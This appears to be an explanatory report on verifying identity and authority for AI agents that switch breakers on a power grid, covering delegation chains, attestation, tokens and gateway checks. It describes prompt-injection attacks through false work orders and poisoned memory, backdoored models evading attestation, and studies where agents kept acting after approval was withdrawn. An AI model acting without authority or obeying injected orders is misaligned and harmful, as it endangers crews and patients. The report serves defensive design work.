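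An agent can start another agent, called a sub-agent, to handle part of a task. The switching agent might start one to read weather reports and another to draft the switching sequence. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues warn in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) that sub-agents can bring in hidden prompts, separate memories and credentials of their own. Letting sub-agents use the parent's key is convenient, but the gateway would then treat a request from the weather reader as if it came from the switching agent.

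Ganesan's design gives each sub-agent its own key, with fresh evidence of where that key is stored, and limits it to a narrower task than its parent's. An agent that moves from a laptop to the cloud gets a new credential, and the old key stays on the laptop. These rules require frequent registration, so an agent that starts fifty sub-agents an hour would need automatic registration, under limits a person had approved beforehand. In a control room, it may be simpler to give the sub-agents no route to the gateway, so that only the parent needs an identity there.

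### When a changed agent becomes a different agent

When the distributor gives the switching agent a newer model, whether the agent keeps its identity under SPIRE depends on which selectors the administrator chose. If the entry specifies only a user account and a file location, anyone who can replace the file can take over the identity. If it specifies the exact fingerprint of the software image, any update to the image leaves the agent without its identity until someone changes the entry.

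Some proposals would identify an agent by its software. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a cryptographic fingerprint of the agent's program as its identifier. The agent supplies a mathematical proof that the program it is running has that fingerprint, without revealing anything confidential about the program. In the paper's prototype, checking a proof takes milliseconds. Otsuka and colleagues describe a proposal that puts a hash of the model's parameters into the identity document, so that any change to the model invalidates the document.

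This rules out silent substitution, but a security patch that fixes one line would give the agent a new identity, and operators who dread the paperwork may put off patching. A more workable arrangement is to keep a stable name and attach a version record to it, listing the approved model, instructions and tools. The distributor can then ask of each change whether the person who approved the agent would want to look at it again. No standard settles this yet, but for the switching agent the answers might be:

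| Change | Register again? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New model, or new version of the same one | Yes, after testing | It may respond differently to the same work order |
| Edited standing instructions | Yes | They set out the agent's role and limits |
| New tool | Yes | The agent can now reach something the approver never considered |
| New owner | Yes | Someone else now answers for it |
| Security patch to the surrounding software | Update the approved fingerprint | The agent's job and reach stay the same |
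| Memory added during normal work | No, but keep a record | It changes with every job |
| Memory imported from another agent | Yes | Nobody has reviewed what it contains |
| Renewed certificate | No | Nothing about the agent has changed |

An agent's memory can change its behaviour without changing the fingerprints of its model and software. If the agent saves a note from a malicious work order saying that breaker 15 is safe to open, the note may influence it for months. Registering the agent again after every saved note would be impractical. Clearing its memory between jobs would be safer, but the agent would lose anything useful it had learned about the network.

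### What attestation can and cannot show

Attestation is evidence of which software is running. In hardware attestation, a chip records a fingerprint of each piece of software as the machine loads it, then signs the list of fingerprints. A verifier compares this list with the fingerprints it expects.

SPIRE's checks are shallower, because the helper relies mostly on what the operating system reports about a process. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a study of how organisations govern machine identities, notes that an agent can hold a correctly issued SPIFFE credential while running a compromised model on a machine that someone has tampered with. Hardware attestation reduces this risk. The study also describes a platform that runs several agents inside one protected virtual machine and combines fingerprints of everything involved into a single attested identity.

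Even perfect attestation verifies only what the machine loaded. A matching fingerprint shows that a large language model's weights are the approved ones, but not what the model will produce when the agent reads new work orders. Prompt injection does not change the software, so an agent following an attacker's instructions still passes attestation. *Who Governs the Machine?* concludes that verified hardware is not enough for governing agents.

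A more basic difficulty arises when the model runs on a supplier's computers. South notes that SPIFFE depends on knowledge and control of the infrastructure. The distributor can measure the program on its own server that sends text to the model and carries out the replies. It can't measure the model, which chooses the breaker to open, and the supplier could replace the model without changing its product name.

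The distributor can run a model with downloadable weights on its own machines, where staff can check the files. Closed networks make this more pressing. Alternatively, it can ask the supplier for signed hardware evidence, but it then has to trust the supplier and the chip maker as well. A contract can also fix the model version, and the distributor can ask the model the same test questions each week to look for changes. These tests might reveal a careless substitution, but they would probably miss a model built to behave differently in one rare situation.

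### Replacing signatures in equipment that lasts for decades

Each of these steps depends on signatures that nobody can forge. A large enough quantum computer could break most of the signature schemes now in use, including the one in the *Agent Trust Infrastructure* simulation. No such computer is known to exist, but one might be built while equipment installed today is still in use. A protective relay installed this year may still be checking signatures in 2050.

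The US National Security Agency (NSA) says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*, presumably to read them later. Operators have more time to replace signatures, because a forged signature is useless unless some device still trusts the broken scheme. SPIRE replaces the agent's own credential so often that changing its algorithm is easy, but the devices that check it are harder to change, because a device built for a single algorithm can't verify another. The update that adds a new algorithm also needs a signature that the device accepts, so the operator has to install it before the old scheme fails.

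The NSA sets the rules for US national security systems, which include military, intelligence and classified ones. Its list of approved algorithms is called CNSA 2.0, and NSA (2024) guidance applies it to equipment already in the field as well as to new designs. According to conference slides by Stern (2026), systems should use ML-DSA-87 for ordinary signatures, ML-KEM-1024 for agreeing on encryption keys, and LMS or XMSS for signing software and firmware. *CNSA2 Cert and CRL Profile* (Jenkins, 2026), a draft published in July, covers the use of the approved algorithms in certificates, through which these rules would apply to an agent's identity.

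New acquisitions must comply from 1 January 2027. Stern's timeline calls for all equipment on these systems to be capable of quantum-resistant operation by 2030, and for the systems themselves to be quantum-resistant by 2031. The 2027 date is not absolute, since *The 2027 Procurement Gate* (2026) quotes an NSA exception that keeps some already validated systems approved for the life of that validation. atsec's *CNSA Compliance to be Mandatory Starting in 2027* gives 1 January 2028 as the date when CNSA 2.0 becomes compulsory for commercial products that go through the US government's security evaluation scheme. An executive order this year also brought the deadline for the wider federal government forward from 2035 to 2030, according to Otto (2026) in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. None of these deadlines binds a privately owned electricity distributor, although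 it may end up buying the same equipment.

New signature algorithms can fail too. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026), published on 14 May, included HAWK, a scheme designed to resist quantum computers. On 28 July, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found. HAWK's security rests on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Mathematicians had already proved that a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice would make an attack possible, but nobody knew whether an attacker could find such a symmetry until the model did.

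Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports that finding the attack on HAWK took about 60 hours and $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not a specialist in lattices. The attack cut the expected number of steps to recover a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but restoring the intended security would have meant doubling the key size, which would have removed much of HAWK's appeal.

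Anthropic had told HAWK's designers in June. They withdrew the scheme about 17 hours after the public announcement, according to *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS* (Qtonic Quantum Research Team, 2026), and NIST now lists it as withdrawn. Public review exposed the problem before any product used HAWK, so the withdrawal caused little disruption. If a manufacturer had already built it into ten thousand relays, replacing it would have taken years of site visits.

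At the start of December, Anthropic disclosed a result that weakens the mathematics behind the approved algorithms ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which also rely on lattices. As Otto reports, the company says the method breaks neither in practice but leaves it "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. US agencies see no immediate and widespread threat. Still, in an advisory on 2 December, the NSA told owners to list the algorithms they use and identify equipment they can't update. It stressed that being able to replace an algorithm matters as much as the algorithm's strength.

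LMS and XMSS, the schemes for signing firmware, don't use lattices, so a device that checks its updates with one of them could still verify an update replacing ML-DSA if ML-DSA failed. Controllers that can't check signatures will need a gateway in front of them. If the distributor keeps all the cryptography in that gateway, it can replace the gateway every few years and keep the breaker controls unchanged for the rest of their working lives.

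## How a mandate is written and passed on

After confirming the switching agent's identity, a gateway must still determine what the agent may do. The engineer could explain the job to the agent in a sentence, but the gateway cannot reliably check a command against that sentence. The mandate therefore needs separate fields that ordinary software can check.

### The fields

No standard yet specifies what a mandate for an AI agent on a control network must contain. The fields below draw on designs for payments, office software and power systems. The entries are for the breaker job and assume the engineer grants the authority directly.

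| Field | Entry for the breaker job | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The control-room engineer in charge, by name | Nobody can tell who answers for the act |
| Agent key | The switching agent's public key | Any program that copies the mandate can use it |
| Action and target | Open breaker 14 at the named substation | The agent closes breaker 14, or opens breaker 15 |
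| Parameter limits | None, because "open" takes no value (a chlorine pump would need a minimum and maximum dose) | The agent performs a permitted action to a dangerous degree |
| Conditions | The hospital's other supply is live | A safe command becomes unsafe after a fault elsewhere |
| Time window | 13:00 to 15:00 on the day of the job | The agent acts before the crew is ready or after it has left |
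| Number of uses | One | The agent, or someone replaying its request, opens the breaker again after the job |
| Right to delegate | None | The agent passes the job to a program nobody approved |
| Issuer's signature | The engineer's, covering every field above | Anyone can edit the mandate |

Power companies already have a standard for part of this. *Power systems management and associated information exchange* (2026), from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), has been valid since 22 July and covers access by people, automated systems and software applications. The first version, in 2011, already mentioned "automated agents", though these were not yet built on language models. An IEC draft (2025) lists what a device should verify in an access token, including the issuer, validity period, role, area of responsibility, operation and sequence number. The standard works by assigning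 roles, which suits a person who does the same job every day. A role could confine the switching agent to one substation, but limiting it to breaker 14 for two hours would require a new role just for that task.

The limit on the number of uses is harder to enforce than the other fields, because a signed document can't record how often someone has presented it. Schrock (2026), in *EP Bounded Capabilities*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, argues that such a limit needs a shared, lasting record of use alongside the grant. Without that record, Schrock writes, the limit is only "replayable budget metadata". If the distributor had two gateways that could both reach breaker 14 and each kept its own count, the agent could use its single permission twice.

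### Narrowing authority at each link

The engineer may not write the switching mandate herself. Suppose she asks a planning agent to prepare the whole job, and the planning agent hands the switching to the switching agent. Attenuation then limits what each can pass on. If A(i) is the set of actions allowed at link i of the chain, and E(i) is the time when that link expires, every link must satisfy

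A(i+1) ⊆ A(i) and E(i+1) ≤ E(i).

Each holder may pass on only a subset of its own permissions, so the last agent can never do anything that the first grant did not allow, however long the chain. The start time may not move earlier, and the number of further hand-overs allowed must fall at each link. A holder may add conditions but may not remove any. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026), a paper on delegation among agents in office and cloud software, describes software that narrows permissions in this way by taking the intersection of the two parties' permitted resources, actions and data classes, and the union of their prohibitions.

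A gateway can easily compare two lists of breaker numbers, but it needs a current map of the network to decide whether "breaker 14" falls within "all switches on the northern feeder". *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) acknowledges that the test for whether a grant is narrower depends on the domain. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) argues that limiting the resources an agent can reach is easier than limiting everything it might do. This approach suits a distributor because it has already numbered its breakers.

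### Checking a chain of three links

The distributor's grant of authority to the engineer can be the first link, so that the chain also shows whether she was entitled to order the switching.

| Link | Signer | Recipient | Allowed actions | Expiry | Further hand-overs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distributor | Engineer | Open or close breakers 10 to 20 | 18:00 | 2 |
| 2 | Engineer | Planning agent | Open breakers 13 and 14 | 16:00 | 1 |
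| 3 | Planning agent | Switching agent | Open breaker 14 | 15:00 | 0 |

Each link contains the recipient's public key. In *SentinelAgent* (2026), a design for US federal systems, each link also contains a hash of the one before it, so nobody can move a link into a different chain. The switching agent sends all three links along with its signed request to open breaker 14 at 13:20. *AGENTCAP* (2026) describes a check that starts at the last link and works back. Applied here, it would run as follows:

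1. The gateway checks the request's signature with the switching agent's key from link 3, and confirms that link 3 allows the request.
2. It checks the signature on link 3 with the planning agent's key from link 2. Breaker 14 is among the breakers in link 2, and 15:00 is earlier than 16:00.
3. It checks the signature on link 2 with the engineer's key from link 1, and compares the actions and times in the same way.
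4. It checks the signature on link 1 with the distributor's public key, which it has stored since installation.

The gateway also checks at every link whether anyone has withdrawn the grant. *AGENTCAP* requires a fresh check each time, even if the gateway accepted the same chain an hour earlier.

Suppose an intruder edits link 3 to read "breaker 13". The planning agent's signature no longer matches the text, so the chain fails at step 2. Signing the edited link with the intruder's own key doesn't help, because link 2 contains the planning agent's key and the gateway accepts only that key.

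A link also fails if it grants more authority than the link before it. Suppose a false work order misleads the planning agent into giving the switching agent authority over breakers 14 and 15 until 17:00. The signature is genuine, but link 2 doesn't cover breaker 15 or extend past 16:00. The gateway rejects the whole chain, even if the switching agent only asks for breaker 14. *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) requires the verifier to check every link to catch such faults. A gateway that compared only the first and last links would miss this one, because breaker 15 is within the engineer's own authority in link 1.

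These checks take little computing time. In tests with agents that call software tools, *AIP* verified chains of five links in under a millisecond and rejected all 600 attempted attacks. Each link added 340 to 380 bytes. Three links would add about 1,100 bytes, which would take about a second to send over an old substation line running at 9,600 bits per second. That delay is tolerable for planned maintenance but far too long for the automatic protection that trips a breaker during a fault.

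*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current protocols can't show whether anyone validly granted the authority. The first link is therefore only as reliable as the distributor's staff records. If an engineer lost her switching licence last week but is still in those records, the chain will start from authority she should no longer have, even if the rest of it is flawless.

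### Token formats and what the verifier must trust

A mandate can be passed on in several formats, which differ mainly in what the receiving system must trust and who needs a working connection.

OAuth's on-behalf-of tokens come from a central authorisation server. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) uses one field for the principal and another, "act", for the agent. Designers can nest "act" fields to list a whole chain, but Muruaga notes that this records who acted for whom without narrowing the agents' authority. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) adds that existing specifications don't define a consistent way to represent such chains. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Dissanayaka and Senarath, 2025) proposed a procedure in which the user consents to a specific agent, but the draft expired in February 2026. A gateway with the server's public key can check a signed OAuth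 token without contacting the server. However, the planning agent can't narrow a token without asking the server for a new one, so the job stops if the server is unreachable.

A capability token avoids this, because its holder can narrow it offline. In Biscuit, one such format, the token is a list of signed blocks. A holder restricts it by adding a block, for example one that limits it to a single breaker, and anyone who later removes that block breaks the signature. Macaroons, an older format, work similarly but rely on a shared secret. *Agent Delegation Chain* (Asor, 2026) explains that every system that verifies macaroons must hold the key that creates them. Someone who extracted that key from one substation cabinet could therefore write new mandates for every substation that shares it.

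Biscuit uses public keys, so a stolen gateway would reveal nothing useful for forging mandates. It also includes a small logic language for stating restrictions, which the Eclipse Foundation, Biscuit's host, describes as a means of strong policy enforcement. *InterSAGE* (2026) has no such language and only intersects sets and checks signatures. This is less flexible, but a distributor that has to maintain its gateways for years may prefer the smaller program. Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, stays closer to OAuth and lets each token list the tools an agent may call and the values it may pass to them. The texts by Hassan, Asor and Niyikiza are all Internet-Drafts, which anyone may submit and which carry no endorsement.

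A verifiable credential resembles a digital identity card. An issuer signs a statement about a person. The person can later present it to a verifier that trusts the issuer, often revealing only some of its fields. The person can also use the credential to sign a mandate for an agent.

| Format | What the verifier must trust | What must be online |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth on-behalf-of token | The authorisation server, for both identity and permission | The server, each time someone passes authority on |
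| Macaroon | Every other system that holds the same secret key | Nothing |
| Public-key capability token | The root key and its own test for narrowing | Nothing |
| Verifiable credential | The issuer, including its procedure for obtaining the person's consent | The issuer, when it first issues the credential |

The last column covers only how authority is passed on and checked. With any of these formats, a gateway that is cut off from the network may not receive word that the engineer has cancelled the job. For the breaker, a public-key capability token seems to fit best, because the gateway needs only one stored key and the planning agent needs no server. The distributor could still use OAuth in its offices.

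### Payment mandates as a precedent

Online shopping offers a detailed model for these mandates. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants an agent to buy a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100.

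The agent drafts an "open" mandate that lists the acceptable shoes and shops, the maximum price and an expiry date and time. A separate program without a language model shows this draft to the user, who signs it. The signed mandate includes the agent's public key. When the agent finds the shoes at the right price, it signs a "closed" mandate for that exact purchase and presents both mandates. The shop and the payment companies check that the closed mandate stays within the limits of the open one, and must refuse if they find a type of constraint they don't recognise.

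Much of this would suit a distributor. The engineer could sign an open mandate in the morning, and the switching agent could close it at 13:20 for one command. AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a possible attacker and require deterministic code to do the checking. A shop that is unsure can also require the user to come back and confirm.

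But a payment mandate caps the loss. If the agent chooses the wrong shoes, the user loses at most $100 and can dispute the charge, with both mandates as evidence. A mandate to open a breaker can't cap the harm in this way, and no dispute procedure can reverse an injury to the crew. Checking AP2's constraints involves comparing one document with another and sometimes adding up past spending, whereas the breaker mandate depends on conditions that somebody has to measure at that moment.

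AP2 also relies partly on the agent's own software to avoid spending the same mandate twice. Payment companies may reject duplicates, but the specification doesn't require it. A breaker gateway would have to refuse a second use itself. AP2 doesn't currently cover delegation from one agent to another, so it has no equivalent of the link between the planning agent and the switching agent.

### The "Bounded Agents" tests

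Muruaga's paper covers that missing link, along with a problem that limits on single actions cannot solve. An agent that may read confidential files and send email can send the files to an outsider without breaking either rule. Muruaga proposes a gateway outside the model that records everything the agents have done in a session and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden combination.

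In the threat model, the attacker can plant text where an agent will read it, take complete control of one agent or tool, probe the limits of what the gateway allows, and keep this up for a whole session. The attacker can't forge signatures, break into the gateway or work across sessions. The last assumption would be optimistic on a control network, given how long the intruders in Ukraine stayed inside.

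Muruaga proves two results about this design. The first concerns how much harm an agent can do. The operator gives each resource a harm score between 0 and 1 and sets a total budget for the session. Every agent inherits its parent's restrictions and the amount of budget its parent has already used, so it can never reach a resource that its parent could not. By default, the ceiling also drops by 30% at each hand-over, which leaves an agent two steps down with 49% of the original. The harm scores are fixed when the operator installs the system. This is a weakness for a breaker, because the harm it can do changes with the state of the network.

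The second result is that no sequence of permitted actions can produce a forbidden outcome, provided that every such outcome requires at least one pair of actions on the operator's list and the gateway handles requests one at a time. Whichever action of the pair comes second, the gateway will already have the first on record and will refuse the second. The proof does not cover forbidden outcomes that can be reached without a listed pair.

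To test the gateway separately from the model's judgement, Muruaga assumed the attack had fooled the model and inserted the attacker's command directly after the agent's first legitimate step. The test used 609 combinations of task and attack from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging jobs, and 1,054 cases from a second benchmark, InjecAgent.

| Attack | Success without the gateway | Success with it |
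|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out (AgentDojo) | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| Destroying data (AgentDojo) | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulating data (AgentDojo) | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| Stealing data (InjecAgent) | 100% | 0% |
| Stealing data, with one forbidden pair missing from the list | 100% | 39.9% |
| Harmful single actions (InjecAgent) | 100% | 60.4% |

A single omission from the list let through roughly two in five thefts. The 60.4% in the last row matters even more for physical control. Those attacks needed only one action, which the agent was permitted to perform, and the gateway doesn't check the values in a command. At a water plant, it could confirm that an agent may adjust the chlorine dose but would not detect that the new dose was dangerous. A mandate for such an agent therefore also needs parameter limits.

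The protection also reduced the share of users' tasks that agents completed. Across 949 runs, that share fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused everything that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve requests. In a separate test of 99 delegation scenarios, with chains of two to eight links, the gateway gave the expected answer every time. Muruaga personally designed the more elaborate attacks, and all the tests used simulated software, so they provide no direct evidence of how the gateway would perform with real breakers or pumps.

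### From a goal to a permission

The engineer would rather give the planning agent a goal, such as "make the line safe for the crew". That might mean opening breaker 14, opening a breaker at each end of the line, or first moving some customers to another supply. Zhou and Zhang's survey of recent designs, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), points out that different routes to one goal can involve different resources, and that permission for one route need not cover another. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* lists misinterpretation, which no signature can prevent, among five ways in which delegated authority fails.

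Some designs use a model to turn the goal into permissions. Zhou and Zhang describe systems that pick the permissions closest in meaning to the task, then use cryptography to stop anyone widening them. If the model wrongly includes breaker 15, however, the mistake will carry through every later link. *SentinelAgent* puts the goal into the token as text and as a vector (a list of numbers that represents its meaning). Comparing vectors should show that booking a flight is unrelated to switching, but it would probably be much worse at separating "open breaker 14" from "close breaker 14", which use nearly the same words and have opposite effects.

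Muruaga's tests give some idea of how wide this gap is. The gateway also compared each action with a description of the user's task, but 18 attacks still succeeded. In 14 of them, the attacker's action belonged to the same broad class as the task. For example, if the user had asked the agent to write something, the gateway accepted the attacker's calendar entry as another kind of writing.

AP2's approach seems safer for the breaker. The planning agent can turn the goal into a list of switching steps, and a plain program can show the list to the engineer, who signs it instead of the sentence. But each change of plan needs a new signature, and after thirty revisions during a storm she may be signing without reading.

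*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) suggests that people should decide in advance which actions are reversible, which need review and which an agent may never take, and that an agent's authority should shrink as its information becomes less certain. The distributor might let the planning agent order switching steps on an approved list while all its readings are fresh, but only let it propose steps once some readings have stopped arriving. It might also forbid any agent to remove the earth connection that protects a crew.

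### Permitted actions with a forbidden result

Suppose the hospital has two supplies, one through breaker 14 and the other through breaker 15. For a longer maintenance job, the engineer lets the agent open either breaker but never both at once. Muruaga's forbidden pairs apply to types of action, and opening breaker 14 is the same type of action as opening breaker 15, so the distributor would have to define a separate type for each breaker to express this rule. Even then, the gateway would still block the agent from opening breaker 15 after it had closed breaker 14 again, when the hospital was no longer at risk. This is because the pairs are checked against past actions rather than the present position of the breakers, which is what matters to the hospital.

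Writing the list would also be difficult. Twenty breakers make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. In Muruaga's office settings, each list had only three to nine pairs, because its length depended on the number of forbidden outcomes, not the number of tools. A distributor also has few forbidden outcomes, but the combinations that lead to them change whenever a line fails or an engineer reroutes power, so a correct list could become wrong within hours.

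A more robust mandate would include the outcome itself as a condition, namely that the hospital must keep at least one live supply. The gateway, or a system behind it, would then have to work out from current readings whether the next command would break that condition.

Two agents can also produce the forbidden result together. If one engineer's agent opens breaker 14 and another's opens breaker 15, both agents may hold valid mandates. Muruaga's gateway keeps a separate history for each session, and in one test an attack succeeded by splitting a forbidden pair across two sessions. The distributor would need one shared record of all switching, whether by agents or by hand.

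## How authority is checked before an action takes effect

A mandate protects the crew on the line only if something checks it before breaker 14 moves. Security engineers divide this check between a decision point, which decides whether to allow a requested action, and an enforcement point, which sits on the route to the equipment and lets the action through or blocks it. In a substation, the enforcement point would be the gateway in front of the breaker controls. The decision point could run inside the gateway or on a server in the control room.

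The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend that a central decision point verify identity and authorisation for each request. Checking only at start-up takes less work, but anyone who later takes over the session keeps the earlier approval. A central decision point could also keep the shared record of switching that the distributor needs when several agents are working, although the gateway then needs a rule for what to do when it can't reach the decision point.

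### One breaker command, step by step

The sequence below combines parts of several 2026 designs. It is 13:20, and the switching agent wants to open breaker 14.

1. The agent asks the gateway for a challenge, a random number that the gateway will accept only once and only for a few seconds.
2. The agent fills in a fixed form with the substation, breaker, operation, work order, expiry time and challenge. Its software signs a digest, or fingerprint, of the form. The form, the signature and the chain of mandates then go to the gateway.
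3. The gateway discards anything that doesn't fit the form. It rebuilds the digest from the command it is about to send, so the agent can't describe one command and submit another.
4. The decision point checks the signature and every link in the chain, and confirms that nobody has withdrawn the mandate or used it up.
5. It checks current readings. Breaker 14 must be closed, the hospital's other supply must be live, and the remaining lines must be able to carry the extra load.
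6. If everything passes, the gateway marks the mandate as used and sends the command.
7. The controller opens the breaker unless a local interlock prevents it, and the gateway reads the breaker's position to confirm the result.

Each part of the request stops a different kind of misuse.

| Attempt | What stops it |
|---|---|
| Someone records the request and sends it again at 14:30 | The gateway has already accepted that challenge |
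| Someone changes "breaker 14" to "breaker 15" on the way | The signature no longer matches |
| Someone redirects the request to another substation that also has a breaker 14 | The digest names the substation |
| Another program presents a copy of the mandate | It can't sign with the agent's key |
| The request is genuine, but the hospital's other supply failed at 13:19 | Current readings don't meet the mandate's condition |

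The first and third attempts need separate defences, even though they may look alike. If a credential works only once but doesn't name a command, a thief can use it for a different one before the rightful holder does. A credential that names its command but has no limit on use can be used to repeat that command. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) tested the two protections separately on AP2, the shopping protocol, and found that each stops failures the other misses.

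### Checking the present state of the plant

Ordinary office authorisation does not include the readings in step 5. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) tested this kind of check on a standard simulated grid with 14 connection points. The agent in this design has no credentials for the equipment. It can only propose a command from a short list, such as opening a line, and separate software predicts the resulting power flows before releasing the command.

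Rafy replaced the language model with a random generator set to choose unsafe commands 84% of the time when under attack. It produced 421 unsafe commands in 500 attacked trials. Checking only the command's format let through all 421, a filter for suspicious wording let through 210, and a power-flow check let through none. The power-flow result is nearly circular, because Rafy used the same grid model to label commands as unsafe and to check them. When the real lines could carry 20% less than the model assumed, the power-flow check accepted 30% of unsafe commands.

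False readings can do more damage than an inaccurate model. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, simulated a local distribution grid with many solar panels, where the agent and the gate relied on the same data. The agent asked to let some panels export more power, which raises the voltage. An attacker altered the panels' reported readings too subtly for standard error detection to notice, and the gate approved 95% of the unsafe requests. A second gate, which also used a few readings from customers' electricity meters that the attacker couldn't alter, approved 3.1% of them.

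The second gate also rejected 22% of the safe requests, all of which were within 1% of the voltage limit. Xia had chosen requests close to the limit, so both figures come from a hard test. Attacks designed against the improved gate still got 20% of unsafe requests through. For the distributor, this suggests that the reading for the hospital's other supply should come from a meter that neither the agent nor the work-order system can influence.

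### When a permission goes stale

The decision point's answer may be right when it is given but wrong a few seconds later. After step 5 but before the breaker opens, the engineer may call off the job or a fault may cut the hospital's other supply. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. A language model lengthens the gap between checking and acting if it spends time reasoning in between. Zhou and Zhang also point out that queued actions can remain in the queue after their approvals have ended, so checking only the call that started the work isn't enough.

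*Mind the Gap* (2025) proposes combining the checking tool and the acting tool into one operation, so the model has no time to reason between the check and the action. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that this measure, rewritten prompts and monitoring for risky sequences together reduced the share of runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8%, a modest gain for three defences. A stronger approach is for the system that carries out the action to check the permission immediately before doing so.

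### The "Provable Authority" protocol

Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, describe a protocol from ChainIT, a company that sells identity and payment services. They designed it for payments by people, organisations and AI agents. Its central idea is that moving money requires more than a valid signature and a valid grant. An agent can reason, gather evidence and propose a payment, but it never holds the account credentials or has final control over execution.

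The protocol starts from the organisation's own record of who may authorise what. This record has version numbers and sets out each person's role, purpose, limits and period of authority, and any rule requiring a second approver. In the paper's example, a finance director may approve vendor payments of up to $100,000 but needs a second approver above $25,000. She authorises an agent to pay approved cloud-service vendors up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. The grant stays on file permanently as proof that she made it, but the protocol checks whether it is still valid each time someone relies on it.

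That lookup may use a signed snapshot of current status instead of a live query, provided the snapshot is recent enough:

time now − time of snapshot ≤ min(limit for this level of risk, limit in the organisation's policy)

If the risk level allows snapshots up to ten minutes old but the organisation's policy allows only five, a seven-minute-old snapshot fails. High-risk payments always need a live query. The paper acknowledges that anyone who accepts a snapshot may act on a grant that was withdrawn after the snapshot was issued.

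Next, the protocol reserves capacity. Suppose the agent has $5,000 left to spend this month and two $4,000 payments arrive at once. If each check only read the balance, both payments would pass. The protocol handles reservations one at a time, so the first payment reserves $4,000 and the second fails because only $1,000 is left.

The same mechanism could solve the distributor's problem with two agents and two hospital supplies. The distributor would define a capacity that allows only one supply to be out of service at a time. An agent opening breaker 14 would reserve that capacity, and another agent with an equally valid mandate for breaker 15 would have to wait. Unlike the monthly budget, this capacity depends on the state of the grid, so a fault on either supply would have to use it up immediately, without a request from an agent.

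Only then does the protocol issue a credential, which lasts seconds to minutes and works once, for one exact payment. The adapter that connects to the bank rebuilds the payment's digest from the instruction it is about to send. It sends the instruction only if ten conditions hold, including fresh status, reserved capacity, any required approvals, a matching digest and an unused credential.

If the adapter gets no reply after sending the payment, it must check whether the payment went through before trying again. A control network needs the same rule. Telling an open breaker to open does nothing, but if a command to raise the voltage by one step has already been carried out, repeating it raises the voltage by another step.

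Blackburn and four colleagues, all executives of ChainIT, support the design with a worked example and references to the company's patents and product documents. The paper is useful as a detailed list of what a check might cover. It reports no test, prototype measurement or trial, so it doesn't show how often the protocol would stop a bad payment or block a good one.

### Commit-time authorisation

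*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) provides better evidence, from a study of office and coding software. Commit-time authorisation requires a complete, current justification when a change takes effect. This means the approval is still live, the facts it depended on are up to date, any earlier steps are finished, the justification matches the exact change, and nobody has cancelled the route.

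All the evidence for an agent's authority must belong to the same justification. Suppose an engineer approves version 7 of a switching plan, then approves version 8 when the plan changes, but later withdraws the second approval. A careless check would combine the live approval of version 7 with evidence that an approval matched the current plan, version 8, and let the agent proceed. Both pieces of evidence are genuine, but nobody currently approves version 8.

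Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about approvals in AI agent products, 13 of them about one product, OpenClaw. In 12 cases, the software did something other than what the person had approved, even though nothing had changed since the approval. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after a change that should have cancelled it, such as an edit to the approved script.

The study also tested whether agents notice such changes themselves. Five models worked through 18 tasks with instructions to make changes only while the approval and its conditions still held. During each task, the test withdrew the approval or altered something it depended on. Without a warning, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task without authority in 25 of 36 such runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 30. With a timely warning, the figures fell to one and zero, though a warning cannot help once the agent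 has sent its command.

In these tests, a final recheck of authority did not stop a change if approval was withdrawn between the recheck and the change. Only services that verified authority and made the change in one indivisible operation blocked it. These services still allowed every authorised change in the main comparison. The added delay averaged less than a millisecond on a complete path of about 47 to 57 milliseconds.

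When separate services hold the approval and the data, the approval service can issue a short-lived, single-use reservation, much like the credential in *Provable Authority*. A reservation can remain valid after the approval behind it is withdrawn, so a short time limit is safer, but legitimate work fails if the limit is too short. With sixteen workers sharing one program, almost no reservations lasted long enough with a limit of 100 milliseconds, while nearly 99% did with a limit of one second, as long as the workers weren't changing the same item.

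| | *Provable Authority* | Commit-time authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Payments | Office and coding software |
| Where authority comes from | The organisation's record of who may authorise what | A live approval for the exact change |
| Last step | The payment adapter uses up a single-use credential | The service checks authority and makes the change together |
| Evidence | A worked example | Tests with five models, timings and computer-checked proofs |

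A gateway can copy only part of this. It can lock its own records while it uses up a mandate, but it can't stop the grid from changing. The distributor can shorten the time between the last reading and the opening of the breaker but can't eliminate it, so a line may still fail in between.

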